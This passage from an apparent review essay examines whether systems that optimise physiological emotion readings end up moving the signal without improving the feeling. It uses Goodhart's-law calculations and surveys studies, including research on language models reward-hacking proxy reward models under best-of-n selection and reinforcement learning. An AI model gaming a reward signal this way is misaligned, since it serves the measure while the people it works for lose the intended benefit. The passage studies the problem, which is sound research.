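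A larger experiment gave less encouraging results. *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a system that estimates valence from the difference in alpha waves between the left and right sides of the forehead, and turns the estimate into music. Twenty-two people tried to make themselves feel happy or sad, and the analysis found no significant effects of which emotion they were aiming for. The system used one preset measure, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues trained a classifier for each person. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, but the evidence that people can steer such music with their emotions comes from only three men.

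### A controller tested on simulated people

In *Closed-Loop Tracking and Regulation of Emotional Valence State From Facial Electromyogram Measurements* (2022), Branco, Ehteshami and colleagues designed a controller that estimates valence from the zygomaticus major, the smiling muscle. The controller, which has never regulated a living person's emotions, has one mode for raising low valence and another for lowering high valence.

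The muscle recordings were real. They came from an existing dataset for which 32 people watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated the valence of each from 1 to 9. Conflicting records made nine people's data unusable. From the recordings of the other 23, Branco and colleagues estimated how each person's valence had varied, and used the results to build a simulated version of that person. In the simulation, valence changes from one step to the next according to

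x₂ = x₁ + ε + s + u

where x₁ is the current valence, x₂ is the valence at the next step, ε is random variation, s is the influence of the surroundings and u is the controller's action. The simulated valence then generates a simulated muscle signal:

z = α + βx + ω

Here α is the muscle's baseline activity, β is how strongly it responds to valence, and ω is measurement noise. The simulation also generates a yes-or-no feature that is more often yes when valence is high. A filter estimates valence from both features, and the controller uses the estimate to choose the next u.

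Everything inside the loop was simulated, including the person's response to the controller. The stimulus was a number added to the person's valence. Branco and colleagues suggest that a real version could use music or lighting instead.

The statistical analysis excluded six of the 23 simulated people because their estimated valence was much the same in periods meant to have high and low valence. Among the other 17, the controller raised valence significantly in low periods and lowered it significantly in high ones. For seven of them, it worked reasonably well in all the scenarios. For the remaining ten, lowering valence worked more often than raising it.

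Real people rated the music videos years before the controller existed, so their ratings cannot independently measure its effects. The simulation could not have revealed a separation between reading and feeling either, because in its equations u can affect the muscle only by changing valence. Nothing in the simulation can make a person smile without making them feel better. The results show that the controller can work if this model of emotion is right, but they do not test the model.

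### Pictures chosen by brain signals and by ratings

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, describe a system that generates pictures to bring a person's EEG closer to a chosen pattern. If u is a picture, g(u) is the EEG it produces and f extracts features from that EEG, the system looks for

u* = arg max sim(f(g(u)), y)

where y is the target set of features and "sim" is a measure of similarity. In words, it looks for the picture whose EEG response is most like the target.

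MindPilot uses a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the scores of new pictures from their similarity to those already scored. It needs one because g involves a brain, so a computer can't calculate which small changes to the picture would improve the score, as it could with an ordinary neural network. The system moves towards pictures with higher predicted scores, and an image generator produces them. It also blends features of successful pictures and adds some unused ones, so that it doesn't get stuck on variations of a single idea. Each new round of scores improves the surrogate's predictions.

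Li and colleagues ran most of their tests without live participants, using neural networks trained on recordings from ten people to predict EEG from a picture. In one of these tests, the average similarity to the target was 0.60 for random pictures and 0.85 at the best step of the search.

They then tried the system on ten people in real time. Each person studied a target picture for a minute and then looked at a series of others for five seconds each. The system used EEG to choose the pictures, while the participants rated how similar each one was to the target. The ratings rose over ten steps. Li and colleagues also found that the EEG scores correlated with the ratings, but that analysis covered only six people because they had excluded the other four for poor recordings. The study materials contain no numerical threshold for exclusion.

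In this task, the loop optimised a brain signal while a separate rating measured whether the loop was achieving its purpose. This design is a good model for an experiment on emotion, although these participants judged the similarity of pictures rather than their own feelings.

In the emotion experiment, Li and colleagues used participants' ratings as feedback instead of EEG. People looked at each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 for sad or unpleasant to 1 for happy or pleasant. The system used these ratings to choose the next pictures. Over ten steps, the mean rating across ten people rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

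The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether optimising EEG improves a person's mood. It does show that the system could find pictures that people rated as more pleasant, but this is a modest achievement. Most of the 127 pictures in the starting pool came from collections made to evoke particular emotions, so the pool already included pleasant ones. The system was also optimising the ratings, so they were no longer an independent measure.

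Even when EEG provides the feedback, the system might find a picture that produces the target pattern but not the intended experience. This can happen because, as Li and colleagues point out, several distinct stimuli can produce similar EEG responses.

### A robot rewarded for smiles and sweat

The social robot of Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, is meant to learn how to respond to a person's emotions during a game of checkers. At each step, it can show an angry, happy or neutral face on its screen, and can make the game harder, easier or leave it as it is. A camera classifies the player's expression, and a wearable sensor counts peaks in skin conductance. The robot's reward is

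r = ⅓ × (GameScore + 2 × EmoScore)

EmoScore = FaceScore × (1 − e^(−number of peaks))

GameScore is +1 when the player is losing and −1 when the player is winning, which is supposed to keep the game challenging. FaceScore is +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry one. The number of peaks represents the intensity of the emotion. Some examples show how the parts combine:

| Player's face | Peaks in skin conductance | Player is | Reward |
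|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 3 | Losing | 0.97 |
| Happy | 3 | Winning | 0.30 |
| Happy | 0 | Losing | 0.33 |
| Angry | 0 | Losing | 0.33 |
| Angry | 3 | Losing | −0.30 |
| Angry | 3 | Winning | −0.97 |

When skin conductance shows no peaks, the robot gets the same reward for a happy face as for an angry one, so it gains nothing from a player who is calmly content. It would get the most reward from a losing player who smiles and whose skin conductance keeps jumping. That player might be delighted, but might also be smiling politely while startled by the robot's arm movements.

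The robot has not yet been set to maximise this reward with real players. To spare people the long and potentially unpleasant trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning, Chu and colleagues had five people play for about 36 minutes each against a robot that chose its expressions and difficulty changes at random. Six algorithms then learned how the robot should behave from the 232 recorded steps.

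Chu and colleagues evaluated the algorithms by having each one predict the total reward from the start of a game and comparing the predictions with the recorded average of −1.36. Most of the predictions were too high. One reached 323.68, although the total could not exceed 100 under the researchers' settings. The most accurate algorithm came within 0.23 of the recorded average.

This comparison can expose absurd predictions, but it is a poor test of what the robot learned. The recorded rewards came from random behaviour, so an algorithm that had found a better way to behave should predict a higher total. Only new games with people could show whether its behaviour was better. Chu and colleagues did not track self-reports of emotion, and they acknowledge that facial expressions only approximate what a person feels.

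Using existing recordings is not unusual in this field. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) also uses an existing dataset, which researchers collected from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### How often researchers close the loop

In *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025) looked for games that collect data about human players, infer something about the players' experience and change the game's content in response. In the version revised in June 2026, they started with 672 records from 2015 to 2025 and kept 23 studies.

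Many of the other records were duplicates or irrelevant, so the proportion is less informative than the reasons for exclusion. Of the 172 reports that passed the first screening, 45 were excluded because they had no complete loop or no adaptation, and another 20 because they had no experiments with people. The final 23 are not a complete count of such games, because the search required terms for automatically generated content and for horror, stress or anxiety, and so would have missed many games about other emotions.

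Only seven of the 23 studies had emotion as an objective, whereas 20 aimed to adjust difficulty. Lopes and colleagues distinguish affect-informed adaptation, which uses emotional information for some other purpose, from affective adaptation, which aims to change the emotion itself. A game that becomes easier when the player looks frustrated may be designed only to keep them playing. Its designers could call it a success if people played for longer but were just as frustrated.

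Only three of the studies combined physiological signals with an emotional objective. One was a horror game by Nogueira and colleagues, which estimated arousal and valence in 24 players and changed the layout, sounds and enemies in response. All three systems followed fixed rules, so they could not learn new ways to change the physiological readings. One of the other studies used reinforcement learning to arrange the levels of a virtual-reality exercise game, but it relied on questionnaires rather than physiological signals.

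Croissant, Schofield and McCall (2023), in *Theories, methodologies, and effects of affect-adaptive games*, found 26 studies that compared an emotion-adaptive game with a version that did not adapt to emotion. Seventeen reported statistically significant benefits. But 16 of the 26 did not test how well their measure detected the intended emotion, and only seven tested it directly against what players said they felt.

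Some of the studies also used the same kind of signal to run the game and to judge the result. Al Osman and colleagues used heart-rate variability both to adapt a game and to measure the reduction in stress they reported. Andrew and Chowanda did the same with facial expressions. A game that changed the signal without changing the feeling would still look successful in such a study. Small samples are another problem. Al Osman and colleagues had 12 participants, which Croissant and colleagues estimate gave the study only a one-in-five chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

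### The search for a direct test

A direct test would need a system that learns which outputs move a physiological reading, and an independent measure of the feeling, taken repeatedly as the system learns. If the reading kept rising after the reported feeling levelled off, it would have stopped tracking the feeling. If both rose throughout, the reading would have continued to track the feeling under optimisation, at least for the length of the test. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

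The University of Groningen's *Affective music player is perfect DJ* (2012), a press release about van der Zwaag's doctoral research, describes the player as able to steer listeners "right towards" the mood they want. A direct test is still needed, because the player had finished learning before the sessions that tested it. As van der Zwaag explains, the player also works by assuming that changes in mood relate to changes in the body, and a direct test would have to examine that assumption.

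Two papers from 2026 test parts of the loop. *The machine can say it but cannot hear it* (2026) compares people's reported emotions with their bodily responses to messages designed to carry emotion. It concludes that the body responds more to how noticeable a message is than to what it means. A system that adapted to these responses could therefore learn to make its messages more noticeable. The experiment did not adapt the messages to people's responses, so it did not test whether adaptation would keep arousal at a given level.

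*Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026) examines a closed loop in which people heard feedback during a demanding task that required quick coordination. The feedback is known to improve performance, but it did not change the overall course of arousal, as estimated from bodily signals. The paper's explanation is that the feedback helps at critical moments without raising or lowering arousal for long. The outcome that improved while the average reading stayed much the same was performance rather than feeling.

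The most encouraging controlled study in the review by Croissant and colleagues is by Liu and colleagues. Their game estimated players' anxiety from heart activity, muscle activity and skin conductance, and adjusted its difficulty accordingly. The researchers had checked the estimate against players' own reports. Players reported less anxiety, performed better and had a better experience with this game than with a version that adjusted to their performance. There were only nine players, but the result suggests that adapting to a physiological reading can improve the feeling too. The study compared two versions of a game, so it does not show what would happen if a system kept learning how to lower the reading.

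The study by Negini and colleagues comes closest to showing that a system can change the signal without changing the feeling. Their game adapted its difficulty to skin conductance, which they treated as a measure of excitement. Compared with a non-adaptive version, it greatly raised skin conductance but had no effect on players' experience as measured by two questionnaires. Judged by skin conductance alone, the adaptation would have looked like a clear success. But the questionnaires covered things like enjoyment and motivation rather than excitement itself, so players may have felt more excited without enjoying the game more.

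## Why optimising a reading can separate it from the feeling

A game can raise a player's skin conductance by frightening them. A sudden bang can also raise it, because the startle reflex makes the player sweat whether or not they are afraid. This is a direct effect, a change in the signal that a stimulus causes without acting through the felt emotion. Most stimuli probably change the signal both directly and through emotion. The recogniser receives only the signal, which doesn't show how much of a change came through the feeling.

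*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Skin conductance can therefore be a valid measure of arousal even though bangs also affect it directly, because arousal still causes some of the variation. Someone who only observes the player can often treat the variation from this direct effect as ordinary measurement error. It matters more once a system chooses the stimuli, because the system will favour those with large direct effects.

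The definition also excludes some recognisers that look accurate, such as one that detects only the tempo of the music in a listener's EEG. Its readings will correlate with excitement because the music causes both, but the excitement does not cause the readings, so the recogniser does not measure excitement.

### Picking the best of 100

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much direct effects can matter. For each stimulus, let

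R = F + D

where R is the change in the reading, F is the stimulus's effect on the feeling and D is its direct effect. Positive values of F are changes that the designer wants. Across the available stimuli, F and D both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0. F has a standard deviation of 1 and D a standard deviation of k, so a large k means that direct effects vary much more than effects on the feeling. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

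The system tries 100 stimuli and keeps the one with the highest R. On average, the highest of 100 values from a normal distribution lies about 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. The expected value of F rises with R along a straight line whose slope is the covariance of F and R (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of R. This gives

gain in reading = 2.508 × sd(R)

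gain in feeling = 2.508 × cov(F, R) ÷ sd(R)

If F and D are independent, cov(F, R) is 1 and the variance of R is 1 + k². With k = 1, the standard deviation of R is √2, or 1.41, so the reading gains 3.55 and the feeling gains 1.77. If F and D instead have a correlation of −0.5 and k = 3, cov(F, R) is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Because this covariance is negative, the feeling gets worse as the reading improves.

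| Spread of direct effects (k) | Correlation between F and D | Gain in reading | Gain in feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 6.64 | −0.47 |

With k = 1, the person loses about 30% of the possible benefit to direct effects. With k = 3, the feeling improves less than half as much as with k = 1, while the reading improves more than twice as much. A designer who compared the two systems by their readings would therefore choose k = 3, even though it helps the person less.

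A negative correlation means that the stimuli with the largest direct effects tend to make people feel worse. For example, if a system used activity in the smiling muscle to measure enjoyment, and the stimuli that tensed the muscle most did so by making people wince, the system would favour stimuli that make people wince. In this model, the feeling falls only when the correlation is below −1/k. That is impossible when k is 1 or less, so modest direct effects can weaken the benefit but cannot reverse it. When k is 3, a correlation below about −0.33 is enough.

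In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same slope for any measure that equals a goal plus a discrepancy, when the goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed. They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which here means k below 1. Pushing the measure ever higher then also pushes the goal ever higher, even though the correlation between them among the top scores shrinks towards zero, an outcome they call "benign".

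In the last row of the table, however, the reading is already a bad guide to the feeling before the system selects anything. Its correlation with the effect on the feeling is −0.19 across all 100 stimuli, and a designer who asked people how each stimulus made them feel might well notice. Choosing from 10,000 candidates instead of 100 multiplies every gain and loss by about 1.5, but it doesn't change the direction of any result in this model. Some other mechanism is needed for a reading to help at first and mislead later.

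### When harder selection backfires

The candidates may be a mixture of two kinds, such as correct and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a language model that writes many answers to a problem and submits the one with the highest score. It reports that trying more answers first helps and then hurts if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more.

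The same could happen with songs. Suppose songs that really calm a listener get an average reading of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and songs that only slow her breathing average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With ten songs of each kind, the highest reading averages 3.0 among the calming songs and 2.3 among the others, so the player usually picks a song that works, and a trial with those twenty songs would make it look quite good. With 10,000 of each, the averages are 5.4 and 5.8, and the player usually picks a song that doesn't work.

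Extreme direct effects may also be more common than a normal distribution predicts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers discrepancies that follow a power law, under which huge values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. In that example, raising the measure without limit drives the goal to its minimum.

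Bodily signals have limits (a heart can only beat so fast), so no real direct effect follows a power law indefinitely. A system could still go wrong if most stimuli had almost no direct effect and a few had a very large one, because those few would fill the top ranks.

### Choosing from a set or generating something new

A generator can make songs with larger direct effects than those in a library of 36 songs. Suppose k is 0.5 for the library and 3 for the generator, F and D are independent, and F varies equally in both. The best of the 36 library songs then raises the reading by about 2.4 and the feeling by about 1.9. The best of 100 generated songs raises the reading by 7.93 but the feeling by only 0.79.

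The generator might also widen the range of effects on the feeling. A piece composed for one listener could please her more than anything in the library, and if both ranges grew in proportion, she would be better off with the generator. But a generator directly controls loudness, tempo and brightness, which can act on the body immediately, and it has no comparable control over what a piece means to someone. The direct effects on the body therefore seem more likely to grow faster than the effects on the feeling.

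A fixed set is also easier to check. People can listen to all 36 songs and report how they feel, but they can't do this for every piece a generator might produce. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a similar check for language models. It involves taking a fixed pool of candidates, examining how their true value changes towards the top of the ranking, and using separate data to decide how hard to select.

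*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives some mathematical support for choosing over generating. It compares two ways to use a reward: picking the best of n outputs from an unchanged source, and retraining the source with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the best of n avoids a severe failure that can occur with retraining. An intuitive reason is that picking the best of n makes any particular output at most n times as likely as before, while retraining has no such cap. When n is 100, a one-in-a-million output therefore has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked. The result does not make selection safe in general, since the 100 candidates may already include misleading ones.

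### Four ways a measure fails

Economists and computer scientists call this family of problems Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The music player of Janssen and colleagues judged each song by nine plays. If the room happened to be cooling during several plays of one song, that song would seem to cool fingers more than it did, and the player would be more likely to choose it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on how agents can reason about a world they are part of, calls it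 the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. With k = 1 and independent effects, for example, a designer should expect the feeling to improve by half as much as the reading. Halving every song's reading makes the forecast more accurate but does not change which song ranks first.

In extremal failure, optimisation moves the system into a range where the reading no longer tracks the feeling as it did before. Lower skin conductance may go with calm in an ordinary listening session, but the very lowest readings come from a listener who is bored or asleep. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolating within the data and extremal failure to extrapolating beyond them. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because readings in the ordinary range may show no sign of it.

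Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between measure and goal. The simplest version is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. A smart home that used skin conductance to keep its occupants relaxed could do this by turning down the heating. The occupants would sweat less but might be just as worried. This can happen even if the designer knows that cold air dries the skin, because the system's reward may still favour turning down the heating.

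Adversarial failure requires another party with goals of its own. The Affective DJ judges each song by the listener's skin conductance during its last thirty seconds, so a record company that wanted more plays could give all its tracks a long, quiet ending. Incentives can also lead the person being measured to produce the signal deliberately. The office workers in Beijing who had to grin to open a door learned to do so because they wanted to get in.

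The direct path from stimulus to signal can contribute to more than one of these failures. If a music player only picks from existing songs, the songs' direct effects on the signal act like extra noise and worsen regressional failure. If the system can change the tempo or room temperature itself, it can manipulate the signal, which is causal failure.

### Why almost any measure could mislead

A designer might hope to find a simplified measure that is incomplete but safe, in the sense that raising it never makes the feeling worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that such measures are very scarce. They study policies, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Two reward functions are "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other:

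J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here π and π′ are policies, and J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected totals under the first and second rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It also requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, roughly some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all the policies the same value, they must rank the policies in the same order. Such a measure therefore cannot leave out some of the true reward's distinctions without also contradicting it.

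An example with three songs shows why the condition is so strict:

| Policy | Reading | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Always play song A | 0 | 0 |
| Always play song B | 2 | 1 |
| Always play song C | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The songs rank in the same order on the reading as on the feeling. But song B ranks above the coin toss on the reading and below it on the feeling, so the pair is hackable. Once a system can mix its actions in any proportion, the reading has to capture the relative sizes of the effects as well as their order.

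The same example shows why the theorem does not mean that every real loop will fail. A system that maximised the reading would settle on song C, which is also best for the listener. The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training would find it or that it would do much harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

The result also depends on the set of policies. If the player can only choose one song and repeat it, there are three policies and no contradiction among them. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. However, the designer's recogniser may not be such a partner. People also tire of songs and remember what came before, so a model of a real listener meets the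 theorem's conditions only if its states include that history.

They advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Finding out how much optimisation is too much requires experiments.

### Over-optimisation curves

The most careful experiments use language models, which developers often train with a reward model. A reward model scores outputs, for example by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as a system optimises such a score harder and harder.

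Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, either by picking the answer it scored highest out of n or by using reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher scores. Finally, they checked the results with the gold model.

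The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. At small d, the score rises in proportion to α. It peaks at d = α/(2β), after which the βd² term outweighs the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the pattern for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different form, d(α − β log d), that also turned downwards.

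Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. In this setup, a penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping the training early and did not improve the trade-off between divergence and gold score.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that with independent normal errors, as in the k = 1 row above, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy. It fell instead, and they think this was mostly due to extremal failure, as optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from.

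An imperfect measure does not have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm in this case, because the score still ranks the answers correctly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. They compare the risk to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

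The latest revision of the curve takes account of how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL divergence. When K is small, allowing more optimisation helps. Once K exceeds about log M, the data no longer support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Their mathematical model is close to the stimulus example, since it treats the task as choosing among independent normal values on the basis of noisy comparisons.

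Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's dependence on M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although plain log M fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better. Either way, the returns from more data are small. Multiplying M by 500 raises √log M by only 40%. If something similar holds for emotion, a recogniser calibrated on a few minutes of one person's data can support only a little optimisation, and an hour's worth would not support much more.

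The decline also appears in an October 2026 experiment on creative writing, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The researchers trained judges to imitate a larger reference model's preferences between stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writers trained by judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak rating from the reference. On average, the ratings later fell from their peak by 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning ones. One judge was also a better trainer when it was 79.2% accurate than later in its own training, when it was 82.3% accurate.

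These results support the earlier worry that a recogniser's accuracy on fixed recordings is not enough to predict how it will perform inside a loop. They do not show that reasoning makes judges worse, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reference also missed some flaws. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the verdict-only judge's writer produced at its peak had the same opening line. A small check with another model as the reference was inconclusive.

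All three experiments used a model as the standard of truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the further gap between the labels people give and what they want. Emotion research has a similar gap between what people report and what they feel. The curves make it plausible that a reading could rise while the feeling falls, but no one knows α, β or the position of the peak for any bodily signal.

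### A test from medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, markers that stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe. A trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out formally. The marker should predict the outcome and capture all of the treatment's effect on it, so once researchers know a patient's marker, knowing the treatment should not help them predict the outcome any better.

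For a recogniser, the stimulus is the treatment, the reading is the marker and the feeling is the outcome. The criterion becomes

P(feeling | reading, stimulus) = P(feeling | reading)

Suppose two songs produce the same reading, but people report feeling calmer after one than the other. The song then carries information about the feeling that the reading misses, and the recogniser fails.

A treatment can improve a marker that predicts an outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a treatment for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the treatment reduced arrhythmias, so it was approved. Later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The same thing would happen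 in an adaptive system if a song lowered a listener's skin conductance but made her more miserable, even though her conductance is usually lower when she feels better.

The comparison with medicine is not exact. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an ideal case in which the treatment changes the marker and the marker changes the outcome, but with a recogniser, the feeling comes before the signal. This makes Prentice's criterion even harder to meet. A noisy signal fails it even without a direct effect, so failing the criterion does not prove that a direct effect exists. For example, if two listeners have the same middling reading, but one has just heard a song that calms nearly everyone, she is probably the calmer of the two.

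Even in medicine, the criterion is "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice", according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. Part of the difficulty is that the marker and the outcome may share other causes, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. A listener who slept badly may sweat more and feel worse, whatever is playing. Comparing people who happen to have the same reading is therefore not the same as holding the reading fixed in an experiment.

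A more practical approach is to compare effects across many treatments, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls "trial-level" surrogacy. For a recogniser, researchers would assign stimuli at random, measure each one's average effect on the reading and on reported feeling, and test how well the effect on the reading predicts the effect on the feeling. Averaging over many people removes much of the noise that makes Prentice's criterion hard to meet. Direct effects would remain, and would show up as stimuli that move the reading much more than the feeling. A generator complicates this test because every new piece of music is a new treatment, and the system may favour a piece because it affects the reading differently from anything in the trial.

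## Ways to change the signal without changing the feeling

Researchers can look for direct effects by exposing people to a stimulus, recording the signal and asking what they feel. *The machine can say it but cannot hear it* reports an experiment in which Jan Argasiński did this with six emotional events in virtual reality. The event that lowered people's mood most had no reliable effect on their skin conductance.

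### Six events at a crash site

Twenty young adults put on headsets and entered a scene of a bus crash at an airport, where they had to decide which victims to treat first. As they worked, the system staged six scripted events in random order. Argasiński had based the events on what 104 paramedics and firefighters described as the most stressful moments of their work.

Participants rated their valence, arousal and six specific emotions at the start and after each event. The table gives each change as an effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across people.

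| Event | Felt valence | Main emotion | Felt arousal | Skin conductance | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | −1.34 | Fear | 0.21 | 1.23 | −1.33 |
| Panicking victim | −1.11 | Sadness | 0.28 | 0.76 | −0.39 |
| Aggressive bystander | −1.32 | Anger | 0.11 | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| Onlookers filming | −1.23 | Anger | 0.03 | 0.42 | −0.53 |
| Scream | −1.21 | Anger | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.93 |
| Miscarriage | −1.72 | Sadness | −0.13 | 0.18 | −0.47 |

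All six events made people feel much worse. Skin conductance rose reliably for the explosion and the panicking victim, and for the bystander only under a more lenient statistical correction. The miscarriage data were about three times as likely if the event had no effect on conductance as if it had one.

Within each person, changes in valence and changes in skin conductance were barely related (r = .13). Conductance also rose slightly more when valence fell less, which is the opposite of the pattern needed to justify a system that treats a jump in conductance as distress. But all six events were unpleasant, and a narrow range of feelings tends to weaken a correlation. Adding a joyful or dull event might have produced a stronger one.

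Skin conductance is supposed to follow arousal, so felt arousal is the fairer comparison, but its correlation with conductance was weak too (r = .21). The explosion had a large effect on conductance and no reliable effect on felt arousal, so it seems to have changed conductance directly. However, people gave their ratings after the event, when a few seconds of alarm could already have passed. The study was also too small to rule out modest changes in felt arousal.

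Argasiński had picked these six events from a set of twenty partly because they produced the strongest bodily reactions in pilot studies with 34 emergency workers. The miscarriage must have produced a strong reaction then. Perhaps professionals react to it differently, or perhaps the pilot studies overestimated its effect, as often happens when researchers select the highest scores.

A training simulator that learned to keep conductance high would probably stage a lot of explosions. One designed to protect trainees from distress by keeping conductance low seems more dangerous, because that goal would not lead it to avoid the miscarriage.

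### Why the baseline matters

Argasiński compared skin conductance during each event with several baselines. Against passive rest, five of the six events appeared to raise it. He called this increase spurious, and the likely reason is that a resting person is not triaging casualties. Moving about and making decisions under pressure can make people sweat whether or not anything explodes. The comparison with rest therefore combines two effects:

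event − rest = effect of the task + effect of the event

Suppose the task raises conductance by 2 microsiemens, an explosion adds 1 and a miscarriage adds nothing. Compared with rest, the explosion appears to raise conductance by 3 and the miscarriage by 2. Compared with a period of similar activity without the event, the increases are 1 and 0. Argasiński chose this activity-matched baseline in advance as the fair test, and three ways of processing the recordings gave nearly the same results.

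An adaptive game that calibrates while the player sits quietly would have the same flaw as the comparison with rest. It could then raise its excitement reading by making the player move their arms more.

The experiment has other limits. Only 16 to 18 people had usable conductance data for any one event. The inexpensive sensor agreed only moderately with a research-grade device and sometimes reached the top of its range. Argasiński analysed averages over whole events, which can hide brief responses. The system followed a script instead of running a closed loop. He argues that better sensors would not help, because such systems monitor the wrong variable. One scenario and two kinds of sensor cannot support a claim that broad, but it is a reasonable worry about skin conductance.

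### Sudden sounds

Sounds much simpler than an explosion can also raise skin conductance. In the virtual classroom of *Selective attention and sensitivity to auditory disturbances in a virtually real classroom*, conductance peaked two to three seconds after a background sound and returned to normal about a second later. This rise is part of the orienting reflex, an automatic response to something new or noticeable. Artificial sounds produced a larger response than wordless human sounds, though the human sounds might seem more meaningful.

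A system can use sound to raise skin conductance if it controls when sounds occur and what kind they are, which almost any phone, game or music player can do. The response to a repeated sound tends to fade, so a system trained to raise conductance might learn to keep its interruptions unpredictable.

Conversation may also change the signal. *The who and what of validation* describes an experiment that induced an emotion in people, then either validated it, treating it as understandable, or invalidated it. When people received validation, their skin conductance rose and their heart rate fell, but their ratings of how they felt did not change significantly. When they received invalidation, their ratings became more positive and their conductance stayed much the same. Induced emotions fade on their own, so the remarks may not have caused all of these changes. Still, a system that measured only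 conductance would have missed the change in how people said they felt after invalidation.

### Breathing and heart-rate variability

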